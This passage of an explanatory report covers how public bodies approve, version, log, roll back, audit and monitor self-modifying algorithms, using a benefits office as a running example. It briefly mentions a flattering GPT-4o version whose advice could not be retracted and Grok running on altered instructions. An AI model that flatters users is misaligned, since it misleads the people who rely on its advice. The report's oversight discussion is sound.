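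The table shows the average sensitivity at the end of three simulations, each of which the team ran 50 times:

| Approval policy | Updates slowly get worse | Updates improve, then alternate between decline and improvement | Model trains on more and more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 95.8% |
| Compare with the last version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 95.6% |
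| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 95.8% |
| Compare with all approved versions, with an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 95.2% |

In the first simulation, each update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, and the measure that got worse alternated. Each update was acceptable on its own, but two in a row left both measures 1.25 points lower. The policy of comparing each update only with the previous version approved about nine of these updates. Comparing with the first version largely prevented this, but it did badly in the second simulation. There, the models had become much better than the original, so they could lose a lot of that progress and still pass.

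The policy in the last row requires a new version to hold up against every version approved before it. It also limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 within a moving window of 15 rounds. Each test uses part of this allowance, and that part becomes available again when the test leaves the window. When every proposed update was a large improvement, this policy took longer to approve them than the simpler policies did.

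Feng and colleagues designed the first simulation to provoke bio-creep, so it doesn't show how often ordinary developers would cause it. The risk may be greater with a self-improvement loop, which can propose versions far faster than a company's staff can and keeps whatever passes.

Their best policy also depends on fairly stable conditions. In a further simulation, where a version that looked better in one period was worse in the next, average specificity was 69 per cent with the error budget and 71 per cent with no updates. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), looks for approval methods that work when the data shift, since the earlier guarantees don't cover that case. Those guarantees are weakest when claimants' circumstances are changing, which is also when a benefits office most needs updates.

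No automatic policy can limit errors indefinitely without also holding back many good updates, so Feng and colleagues suggest experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between. The expiry date in the benefits office's plan would force such a review. The office should also change its accuracy test to compare each new version with all the earlier ones.

### Substantial modification in the EU

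Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must carry out a *conformity assessment* before the system goes into service. The provider is the company or public body that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. The assessment covers requirements such as data quality, accuracy, documentation and human oversight.

Article 3(23) defines a *substantial modification* as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after such a change. For systems that continue to learn in service, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and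 included them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 adds that the provider must have assessed these changes.

If the weight on changes of address falls from 8 to 6 under the benefits office's plan, no new assessment is necessary. The office does need a new assessment if it starts using the scores to stop payments, because that changes their purpose. Many cases in between are unclear. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), part of a think tank series with support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of an employer that regularly retrains its recruitment software on the past year's applications. Accuracy may shift slightly between demographic groups, and the Act contains no figure for how large a shift is too large.

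For benefits and most other public services on the Act's high-risk list, the provider assesses its own system, without an outside body. "Approved in advance" may therefore mean approved by the company that sells the system. A provider can avoid later assessments by setting wide limits on future changes at the start, which CERRE calls a strategic choice. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description of future changes has to be. A plan that let every weight range from 0 to 100 would be hard to reconcile with the accuracy requirement, but there may be no outside check on this before release. An authority that buys such a system can insist on narrower limits in the contract.

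Anyone who substantially modifies another provider's high-risk system becomes its new provider and takes on the provider's duties. In another of CERRE's examples, a personnel department adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off through a settings page that the supplier built for this purpose. It is unclear whether this is a substantial modification. If it is, a benefits office that changes similar settings could become legally responsible as a provider.

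The rules also apply to each system separately. CERRE describes a hospital where one program rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to set the sensitivity of its ward alarms. If the supplier of the risk program recalibrates it within an approved plan, the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm program. The same could happen if a housing department used the benefits office's scores.

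Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn in service to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. The article doesn't prescribe a method, but random checks would be an obvious candidate. Its wording may not cover a model like Rotterdam's, which learned only when staff retrained it each year. Article 10, on training data, partly fills the gap by requiring providers to look for possible biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs.

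Compliance with the AI Act doesn't settle whether a decision is lawful under national law. If the formula decided claims by itself, a French court could object that nobody had validated the new weights, even if they stayed within the limits of a documented plan.

### Which public services, and from when

The high-risk list in Annex III covers some of the systems in earlier sections but not others:

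| Use | High-risk under Annex III? |
|---|---|
| Deciding who gets an essential public benefit, or reducing, stopping or reclaiming it | Yes |
| Choosing benefit claims to check | Probably, because the checks concern eligibility |
| Assessing the health risk of arriving travellers, as Eva did | Probably |
| Deciding on admission to university | Yes |
| Choosing tax returns for an ordinary audit | Probably not |
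| Timing traffic signals | Only if the software is a safety component |

The list also includes many uses in policing, migration, the courts and public employment. A provider may treat a listed system as not high-risk if the system performs only a preparatory task and poses no significant risk, but this exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. A model that ranks claimants by their personal circumstances almost certainly profiles them.

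The 2026 Omnibus postponed these duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The rules for systems on the Annex III list now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, the National Law Review reports. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already in use may have longer. The Act's original text gave public authorities until August 2030 to make their existing high-risk systems comply, unless significant design changes made the rules apply sooner.

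The European Commission has so far given more guidance on which systems are high-risk than on when a change is substantial. It published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* in May 2026. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Act Update* that the guidelines are not strictly binding but will influence regulators. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the draft deals only with classification and that guidance on the obligations will follow.

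In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE recommends that the guidelines list changes that do and don't count as substantial, as EU guidance on medical software already does. Such lists would help a benefits office more than another general definition if they included examples of monthly refits.

### Medical devices with change plans

The US Food and Drug Administration has the most developed system for approving changes in advance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the agency traditionally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects the device to stay largely the same. Important later changes generally require a new submission, but a manufacturer with a *predetermined change control plan* can make the changes described in the plan without submitting again.

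The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan contain three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their impact.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If a change goes beyond the plan or fails its criteria, the manufacturer must make a new submission, as Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains. Someone outside the company therefore reviews the limits before any update is made under them. The AI Act doesn't require this outside review for a benefits model.

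*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The developers retrained the model and tested it on patients whose data was not used in training. The model's overall sensitivity and specificity had to meet the same targets as the original device. For subgroups of patients, the developers checked that the new version was not appreciably worse than the previous one. The fixed targets protect overall accuracy from bio-creep, but accuracy for subgroups could still decline over many updates if each version were compared only with the one before it.

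Few devices have such plans, although researchers disagree about how many. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43, or 5.4 per cent, had a plan, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. But *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 28 plans among 168 devices from 2024 alone, and *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counts 22 among radiology devices from 2025. These add up to 50, more than the 43 reported for all three years. Inconsistent records may be part of the reason. The radiology review found that the FDA's database and its summaries of individual devices disagreed for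 9 of the 34 radiology AI devices with plans.

Most planned changes in radiology involve retraining on new data, making the software compatible with more equipment, or optimising the algorithm. Staff can supervise all of these changes. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that the AI devices on the market were locked, and there is no clear evidence that any authorised device has learned unsupervised since then. The FDA does not rule out unsupervised learning, since a manufacturer can propose automatic updates if the plan identifies them.

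The radiology review found that the public summaries described no continuous performance monitoring and gave no thresholds at which drift would trigger retraining, so the public can't easily check these details. The manufacturers may have given them to the FDA confidentially, but a hospital that relies on the summary doesn't know when its software is due to change.

The MHRA, the United Kingdom's medicines and devices regulator, has agreed principles for change plans with its American and Canadian counterparts. The MHRA's *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices* keeps planned changes within the device's original purpose and calls for ways to detect a failing change and reverse or stop it. The principles also apply to devices in NHS hospitals, but they are guidance for manufacturers and don't by themselves permit a device to learn unsupervised. A hospital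 that links several programs would also want its suppliers to announce each update, so that it can test the whole chain.

The EU is considering change plans in its medical device law as well. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains that manufacturers often sell static models in Europe because reassessing every update is costly. The plans would help only with changes that a manufacturer can foresee when it applies, which is often impossible with innovative systems.

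Some of this experience carries over to public services, but medicine has an advantage in testing. Fibresolve's developers could compare its output with patients' diagnoses. If a benefits office counts every uncontested demand for repayment as a correct finding, it can test its model just as strictly and still approve a version that harms claimants.

### Monitoring instead of a locked version

Advance approval is based on the assumption that the main danger comes from changes to the system. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine*, question the emphasis on whether an algorithm is locked or adaptive and want regulators to prioritise monitoring risks. They worry that the way a system responds to its surroundings may change unexpectedly. Technology Networks' *Keeping Algorithms on Lockdown* quotes their warning that subtle parameter updates or new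 types of data can cause serious mistakes without anyone recognising the cause.

The example of the demolished housing blocks supports their case. The office's checks became half as productive while the formula stayed as approved, so a regulator who examined only modifications would have had nothing to examine. Feng and colleagues' simulation with shifting data also supports it, because even a careful approval policy chose versions that soon turned out worse.

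One reply is that monitoring finds harm only after it has reached people. If the office needs two months to notice that a new version mostly selects honest claimants, it will already have checked 2,000 claims. With tax audits, the delay would be much longer. Approval in advance can stop at least the faults that a test on old cases would reveal.

Monitoring is also easier if the system stays the same for a while. If the weights change every night and the results get worse, the office has to work out whether the new weights or a change in claimants' circumstances caused this. If it keeps each version for a month and runs the old one alongside the new, it can compare them on the same claims, although locking a version does not guarantee that it is safe.

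These replies are good reasons to keep advance approval, but they don't resolve the point about drift. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess them before release and monitor them afterward. The benefits office could do the same by adding a line to its plan that requires an official to review the formula, whether or not it has changed, if for two months in a row fewer than 250 of the 1,000 monthly checks find a wrong payment.

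## Version control: what can be reconstructed and undone

Under the benefits office's change plan, the old version stays in service if a new one fails its tests, so the office must keep a complete, working copy of the old version. It also needs that copy if a claimant asks in June how her claim was handled in March. Saving every version and recording who changed what is called *version control*. Software engineers developed it for program code, but in a learning system the code may be the part that changes least.

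### What a version contains

Everything that can affect an output belongs to the version, apart from the facts of the individual claim. The benefits office's systems have at least ten such parts:

| Part | What goes wrong if the office didn't save it |
|---|---|
| Code | Nobody knows which steps turned a claim into a score |
| Parameters | The formula has no weights |
| Threshold | A claim with 45 points led to a letter in March, when the cut-off was 41, but not in January, when it was 48 |
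| Training data, or a fixed reference to it | The old version still runs, but nobody can find the past cases that caused a fault |
| Random seeds | A rerun of the random checks picks other people |
| Prompts | The language model summarises the same letter differently |
| Stored memory | The agent's note about payslips is missing, so the rerun doesn't ask seasonal workers for them |
| Searchable documents | The program finds this year's housing circular instead of last year's |
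| Software libraries | A newer release may order tied scores differently, so claims 1,000 and 1,001 swap places |
| Supplier's model | A newer model does the work of the old one |

A *seed* is the number from which a computer calculates a series of seemingly random numbers. The same seed gives the same series, so an office that records it can repeat a draw exactly. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes the US State Department's yearly lottery for 50,000 immigrant visas, whose software apparently took random numbers from the computer's operating system. Nobody could repeat such a draw, even with the complete code. Even if the seed is recorded, an official could try several seeds and keep the one that favours a friend. To prevent this, Kroll and colleagues suggest mixing numbers from several sources, such as a public draw and the applicants.

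Language models are harder to replay, even with all ten parts saved. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the same one-letter request for two weeks, and the probabilities it gave for the next word kept fluctuating slightly. Suppliers process requests in batches, so other customers' requests can affect the calculation, and a repeated request may go to a different chip. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model writes. The office should therefore save the summary the official read as well as the means of producing it.

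### Hashes and decision logs

A *cryptographic hash* is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. A common method, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters, whether the file contains one word or a million claims. The hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. Any change to the file produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

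The office identifies a version by listing the version's parts with a hash for each, then hashing the list. If two versions have different hashes, the lists show which parts changed. But the office usually has no file of a supplier's model, so it can only list the model by name. If the supplier changes the model and keeps the name, the office's hash stays the same. An office that kept only the hashes could recognise an old version if somebody produced it, but could not rebuild it.

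The *decision log* records which version of the algorithm produced each decision. Each entry needs the claim number, the time, the version's hash, the score, the result and the facts as the system read them. It needs the facts because the database can change later. If the office refused Maria's heating claim in March and she corrects her income in April, a rerun on April's database would use a different income from the one the system used in March. Each entry can also include the hash of the previous entry. Anyone who alters an old entry then has to alter every later one to keep the hashes consistent, and an outsider who has kept a recent hash can detect this.

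### A fault in version 14

Suppose the formula that refused Maria €400 on 10 March was version 14. No new appeal results came in for two weeks, so it stayed in service and decided 3,000 claims, granting 1,100 and refusing 1,900. On 24 March an official discovers that the refitting program had misread some appeals. People had lost them by missing a deadline, but the program took this as evidence that their heating costs were reasonable. That had lowered the weight on heating from 2 to 1.8. The office now has to do the following:

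1. It takes version 14 out of service and stops the nightly refit.
2. It searches the log for version 14's hash. A search by date would be less reliable, because one of the office's computers might have installed the version a day late.
3. It reruns the 3,000 claims on version 14 with the saved facts. The results should match the log. If 12 don't, the records are incomplete and staff have to examine those claims by hand.
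4. An official removes the deadline cases from the data, refits the formula, gets a weight of 2 and approves the result. The office reruns the claims on this version.
5. It compares the results, pays what it owes and writes to the people affected.

The corrected version grants 1,340 claims, so the office owes €96,000 to 240 people, including Maria. Nobody loses money, because the corrected weight is higher. If the original weight had been too high, the office would have paid people who weren't entitled, and it would have to consider whether it could lawfully reclaim the money.

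The other 1,660 refusals stand, but the office gave the people refused a calculation with a wrong weight in it. It has good reason to write to them too, especially if they can still appeal. If the lists of hashes show that the same refitting program produced versions 9 to 13, the office also has to check the earlier decisions made with those versions.

Finding the people affected would be harder if the office had used the faulty formula to choose whom to check. Whether a claim is among the top 1,000 depends on the scores of all 100,000 claims that month, so the office could not rerun the selection from a log of only the 1,000 selected claims. With a complete log, the office might find that 150 people should not have been selected, and could at least apologise to them.

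### Identifying, replaying, explaining and reversing

The office used several abilities in this example that people often lump together as "traceability":

| Ability | What it takes | Maria's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the version | Its hash in the log | Version 14 |
| Replay the decision | The complete version and the facts as they stood | 32.4 + 15 = 47.4, so no payment |
| Explain the decision | A reason for the rule as well as the calculation | There was no good reason for 1.8 |
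| Reverse its effects | Legal power, money and a way to reach her | She gets €400, but in April |

An office may know which version made a decision and still be unable to replay it, as with the visa lottery. Even a perfect replay may explain little. Running version 14 again will produce the same refusal for Maria, but her right to reasons entitles her to more than the calculation. Publishing the code wouldn't help much either because, as Kroll and colleagues point out, the source code of a machine-learning system shows how it learns but not the rule it has learned.

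An office can reverse decisions without being able to replay them. If it had lost the facts of the 3,000 claims but still knew whom it had refused, it could pay all 1,900 people. That would cost €760,000 instead of €96,000, and most of the money would go to people who weren't entitled to it. It could also ask everyone to apply again, but some of those who most need the money might not reply. Good records make the remedy cheaper and more accurate, but someone still has to decide to provide it.

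### What a rollback leaves behind

A *rollback* puts an earlier version back into service. On 24 March the office could probably restore version 13 within minutes. But if it left the nightly refit running, the program would read the same appeals and could produce 1.8 again by the next morning. The office also has to repair the update rule or the data.

Rolling back the algorithm doesn't pay Maria or repay the loan she may have taken out to cover her heating bill. When OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o, it could not take back the advice the flattering version had already given.

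The fault can also distort later data. Some people refused by version 14 will appeal, and their results will go into the file for future refits. If each record shows which version made the decision, the office can leave those appeals out. But it cannot add the claims of people who didn't apply because they had heard about the refusals. If the system is an agent, the office must also restore its notes file, or a bad note will remain after the rollback. Restoring the file may erase two weeks of useful notes.

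Old versions can be out of date. If parliament changed the law on 15 March, a version from before that date would apply the old rules. An office that relies on rollback should test now and then whether the previous version still runs and is still lawful.

### Sealed envelopes and proofs

Only people who trust the office will believe a log that it keeps itself. Kroll and colleagues propose a remedy based on *cryptographic commitments*, which work like sealed envelopes. A computer calculates a short code and a secret opening key from a file. Nobody can work out the file from the code alone. The office can later reveal the file and the key, and anyone can check that they match the code. The office cannot swap the file for another in the meantime.

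In Maria's case, the office would publish a commitment to version 14 before using it to decide any claims. When it decided her claim, it would publish one commitment to the facts and another to the result. It would then add a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else. Kroll and colleagues illustrate the idea with two millionaires who want the richer one to pay for lunch but don't want to disclose their wealth. The office's proof would show that the version in the first commitment, applied to the facts in the second, gives the result in the third. If Maria went to court, the judge could order the office to open all three commitments and, if it refused, could assume that their contents would damage its case.

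Together these tools establish what Kroll and colleagues call *procedural regularity*, meaning that the office fixed its rules beforehand and applied them consistently. They don't establish that the rules are good. Version 14 would pass, and so would a rule that refused everybody with a foreign surname. A proof can cover some narrower properties, such as whether a score would stay the same if the applicant's gender were reversed. But somebody has to define the property first, and other facts can stand in for gender. The proof also doesn't show that the facts in the envelope are true. In a lottery, an official could invent applicants and give away their winning places, and the proof alone would not reveal it.

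Cryptographic commitments would also let the public see when a self-modifying system had changed between decisions. Anna's payment and Maria's refusal would refer to different commitments, so the public could tell, without seeing either formula, that two versions had decided their claims. If the system updated after every claim, each claimant would have a separate commitment, and there would be no common rule whose consistent use could be proved.

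The office could instead commit to the update rule and prove that each version followed correctly from the one before, but such proofs take a lot of computation. Researchers who developed them for training call their method a first step in a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, and leave models beyond logistic regression, a technique about as simple as the office's formula, to later work. Chauvin and colleagues report that one system needs several minutes to prove an inference result for a language model with 13 billion parameters. Version 14 would also pass a check of this kind, because the refitting program ran its faulty code exactly as written.

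### Models that suppliers change or retire

If an office rents a language model, the supplier decides how long the office can rerun past cases on the same version. Suppliers usually offer dated versions, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, which are supposed to stay the same until the supplier withdraws them. An undated name may later refer to a newer version.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants. It may give as little as two weeks for previews, and it can shorten any of these periods because of safety or compliance concerns. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the full six months in 2026. But on 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, three months later, and its list includes no reason for the shorter period. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days, down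 from at least six months in an earlier edition, and Claude Opus 4.5 got exactly 60. Some cloud companies that resell Anthropic's models set their own dates.

These periods are short compared with the length of an appeal. If a claimant's case reaches court after a year, the model recorded in the log may no longer be available. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its released models for at least as long as the company exists. This keeps a later replay possible in principle, but customers cannot use the stored copies. OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. An office that needs this should negotiate it before signing the contract.

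Other parts of a version can disappear along with the model. A model that the office has fine-tuned, meaning trained further on its own examples, shuts down with the model it is based on. OpenAI also set 30 November 2026 as the end date for a service that stored customers' prompts, and told customers to move the prompts into their own code. In the October 2026 version of its interface, Anthropic removed the settings that control how randomly its models choose words, so an office that used them to get more repeatable answers can no longer do so.

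Agencies can also lose access to a vendor's technology for political reasons. In early 2026, all US federal agencies were ordered to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company's dispute with the Department of Defense, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*.

There is some evidence that models also change while their names stay the same. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 *endpoints*, the addresses at which companies offer models, for more than four months in 2025. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the first word or word fragment in the answer. They compared 24 readings with the previous 24 and flagged only very large shifts. They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten companies, but none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can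 download, where users might expect the most stability.

No company confirmed a change; two declined to give details and two never replied. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software around the same model, so 37 is not a count of secretly replaced models. For an office trying to replay a decision, whether the answers differ matters more than why.

A chatbot's standing instructions can change too. Three times in 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with altered instructions. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third.

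Checking one endpoint for such changes every hour would now cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but fewer than a quarter of the endpoints on one large marketplace disclose the probabilities that this check requires. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's ordinary output. It uses inputs chosen so that even a tiny change in the model can greatly alter the answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares a rented model with an authentic copy on the tester's own computer, which can expose a supplier that quietly serves a compressed version to save money. An office that can run such a copy might also consider using it for the actual work. The office would then have the model as a file it can hash and keep, but it would have to pay for the computers and staff.

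Contracts could give public bodies more control. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, released a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Contractors would have to make reasonable efforts to offer the old model and its successor side by side for 30 days before a major change and 15 days before a minor one. Thirty days would be enough for the benefits office to run a month's claims through both models. If contractors identified a change that materially increased bias or weakened safeguards, they would have to report it within seven days.

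Industry objected to the draft, and GSA published a narrower one in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the new draft covers only language models that process government data and doesn't require contractors to disclose source code or weights. GSA also asked whether the clause adequately addresses model changes that could covertly affect the government's data or decisions. Until a final clause is in force, an agency that wants an overlap period has to negotiate one itself.

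### What the law requires offices to record

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The text, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, gives three purposes for this: spotting risks and substantial modifications, monitoring after release, and monitoring by the body that uses the system. The article specifies minimum contents for the records of remote biometric identification systems, including the database searched and the people who verified the match, but it doesn't do so for benefits systems.

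| | AI Act | Finnish law | GSA's March draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to record | Events relevant to risks, modifications and monitoring | Which rules decided a case, and where people took part | Summaries of the steps, which model handled the request, and the sources it retrieved |
| How long | At least six months | At least five years | No general period; 90 days after a security incident |
| Status | Applies to most high-risk public services from December 2027 | In force since May 2023 | Revised in June 2026 |

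According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the six-month minimum applies to providers, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for the public bodies that use the systems. Other laws may require a longer period. Six months would be too short for the version 14 search if somebody discovered the fault in October. The Finnish duty fits that search much better because it starts from the individual case.

A provider could satisfy the wording of Article 12 with a log of errors and unusual scores that doesn't tie each claim to a version. The Act's technical documentation must identify the system's version, but that alone doesn't show which version decided Maria's claim. Guidance can fill this gap. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends logging every output, giving each data set a unique identifier and numbering each training run so that engineers can reconstruct how a model was developed.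 *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even logs with inputs, outputs and model versions fall short where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles and delegation. Such a log might not show, for example, whether an official who followed the system's score had opened the claimant's file.

### Records and the duty to delete

To replay a decision, the office must keep personal data, but data protection law requires it to delete data it no longer needs. The GDPR gives people a right to deletion, with exceptions for data that an authority needs for its public duties or for legal claims. The office can therefore probably keep the facts of Maria's case while she can still appeal. It is harder to justify keeping the complete files of 3,000 people for twenty years in case somebody finds a fault.

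If the office deletes one person's record from the training data of version 14, it can still replay the formula, which needs only its weights to run, but nobody can retrain it exactly as before. The data file will also no longer match its hash, so the office should record that it deleted something and why. The deletion doesn't change the weights, which the person's data may have influenced.

A hash kept in place of deleted facts can still expose them. Maria's heating formula uses a percentage and a number of children, so someone could hash every combination, perhaps a thousand in all, and see which result matches hers. A commitment prevents this by mixing in a long random key. Once the office has deleted both the facts and the key, no one can learn anything about her from the code that remains. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a record-keeping system that combines such commitments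 with safeguards against back-dating and with deletion for which the authority remains accountable.

Contracts can force contractors to delete records too early. GSA's March draft required contractors to delete all government data at the end of a contract, including prompts, outputs, logs and customised models, unless the government directed otherwise in writing. Agencies would have had tools to export their data first, but an agency that forgot to export it would lose the evidence for every decision the system had supported, including those still under appeal.

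## Auditing, monitoring and proof

Good records can show what version 14 did to Maria, but not how often a version makes mistakes. To measure that, auditors have to compare a sample of its decisions with the facts and the law. A *snapshot audit*, which examines one version at one time, can measure the error rate quite precisely. But a self-modifying system may change before the auditors finish, so the office also needs ways to monitor the system as it runs, or to prove something about every version it could become.

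### What 3,000 clean cases support

Suppose auditors pick 3,000 of a version's decisions at random, re-examine each one and find no failure. They may simply have been lucky. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 3,000 clean cases in a row is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

If the true failure rate were 0.1 per cent, the auditors would have about a 5 per cent chance of finding no failures in 3,000 cases. If they find none, they can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent. By the *rule of three*, this upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ n after n cases without a failure. If the auditors find one failure among the 3,000, the limit rises to about 0.16 per cent.

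For a service that decides 100,000 claims a month, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would still mean 100 failures monthly. The limit also applies only to cases like those in the sample, so auditors who sampled last winter's claims have learned little about people who apply in summer. If the checkers overlook half of all failures, the limit doubles to 0.2 per cent.

The evidence is much weaker for small groups. If 60 of the 3,000 decisions concern people who recently arrived in the country, and all 60 were correct, the upper limit on the error rate for that group is still about 5 per cent.

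### From one version to the next

Nothing in this calculation applies to the next version unless the office knows how far an update can move the system. One simple way to find out is to run both versions on the same claims. Where they give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so

failure rate of the new version ≤ failure rate of the old version + share of claims on which they disagree

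Suppose the heating formula passed such an audit while its weight on heating was 2. Version 14 lowered the weight to 1.8 and refused 240 of 3,000 claims (8 per cent) that the old formula would have granted. The audit would then guarantee only that version 14's failure rate was below about 8.1 per cent. The office could have calculated this limit on the first morning, because a computer can count the disagreements without human checkers.

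Each updated version has to be compared with the version the auditors examined. If each monthly update may change 0.5 per cent of decisions compared with the month before, the audit's guarantee could weaken by 6 percentage points in a year. Small approval errors add up in much the same way under a change plan.

*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies a similar problem for *statistical parity*, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. If an office grants 45 per cent of men's claims and 42 per cent of women's, the difference is three percentage points. In the paper's framework, the owner tells the auditor which kinds of model may replace the current one. The auditor then looks for either one replacement that would keep the difference the same or all such replacements.

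Ajarra and Basu prove that this is impossible if the permitted models are too varied. For a limited list of models, they give a sample size large enough to find one suitable replacement. With a 5 per cent risk of error, their formula requires a sample only 58 per cent larger for a million permitted models than for a thousand, but halving the tolerated error quadruples the sample. An office therefore gains more from writing down what may change than from keeping the list very short, and if it lets an agent write any code, the auditor has no list to work from.

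They tested the method on two standard data sets, one on criminal defendants and one on students, by replacing a simpler model with a neural network or a random forest, a model made up of many decision trees. They report that the error for the suitable replacements stayed below 0.005, which is hard to reconcile with their results for 1,000 samples, where the estimation errors are 0.023 for the defendants and 0.008 for the students. The approach also protects groups and not individuals, so an update could keep the difference between men and women at three points and still refuse Maria in favour of another woman.

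### Eight months of checks for one version

Suppose the heating formula wrongly decides 5 per cent of claims, and the office wants to know whether an update has raised this to 6 per cent. It compares a random sample of the old version's decisions with a random sample of the new version's. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of seeing a difference where none exists and wants an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real one, which statisticians call 80 per cent *power*. Each sample then needs

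n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.94) ÷ (0.06 − 0.05)² ≈ 8,150 cases

If the office can verify 1,000 decisions a month, it needs more than eight months to check each version. With monthly updates, eight newer versions would appear before it finished checking the first. Even if it knew the old error rate exactly, it would need to verify about 3,900 decisions from the new version, which would take almost four months.

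With 1,000 decisions from each version, the office would detect the rise from 5 to 6 per cent only about one time in six. It could reliably detect a rise to about 8 per cent. A monthly audit will therefore usually miss an update that harms one more claimant in a hundred, and the office should not take "no significant difference" to mean that the rate has stayed the same.

A complete audit takes longer than the checks alone. Ajarra and Basu note that it can last several months because engineers, lawyers and compliance staff all have to take part. The office could slow its updates to match. If it releases a new version once a year, 12,000 checks are enough to compare each version with the previous one, but the formula then responds to drift only once a year.

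### Alarms that run all the time

An office can monitor the stream of decisions, whichever version made them, instead of auditing each version. An ordinary statistical test is unsuitable for repeated use as results come in, because each repeat adds to the chance of a false alarm. A test with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when run once has about a 19 per cent chance when run ten times on the growing data. A *sequential test* allows for this repetition, so staff can check the results after every case.

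One kind of sequential test keeps a running score. Suppose the office expects 5 per cent of decisions to be wrong and wants to notice quickly if the rate doubles. It adds 13 points for each wrong decision that its checkers find and subtracts 1 for each correct one, but the score never goes below zero. The score tends to fall back to zero if the error rate is 5 per cent and to climb if it is 10 per cent. An alarm sounds at 100 points, which takes at least eight wrong decisions.

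| True error rate | Average number of checks before an alarm | At 1,000 checks a month |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (nothing has changed) | About 14,000 | 14 months |
| 6% | About 2,700 | Just under 3 months |
| 10% | About 220 | 1 week |

The first row shows how often false alarms occur. A lower alarm level would catch a real rise sooner but cause more false alarms. If the office updates its system every day, about 33 of each version's decisions are checked. The alarm can then show that something has gone wrong in recent weeks, but it gives little indication of which version caused the problem.

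The more groups the office monitors, the more false alarms it gets. If it tests 40 groups every month, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, it will get about two a month even if nothing changes. Staff may soon stop taking alarms seriously. A stricter limit reduces the number of false alarms, but real harm then takes longer to detect.

Even with a perfect alarm, errors affecting small groups take a long time to detect. If a group makes up 2 per cent of claimants, only 20 of the 1,000 monthly checks concern its members. To tell with 80 per cent power whether an update has doubled the group's error rate from 5 to 10 per cent, the office needs to check about 430 of its decisions from each version, which takes almost two years. Checking 200 of the group's decisions each month would shorten this to just over two months, but would leave 180 fewer checks for everyone else.

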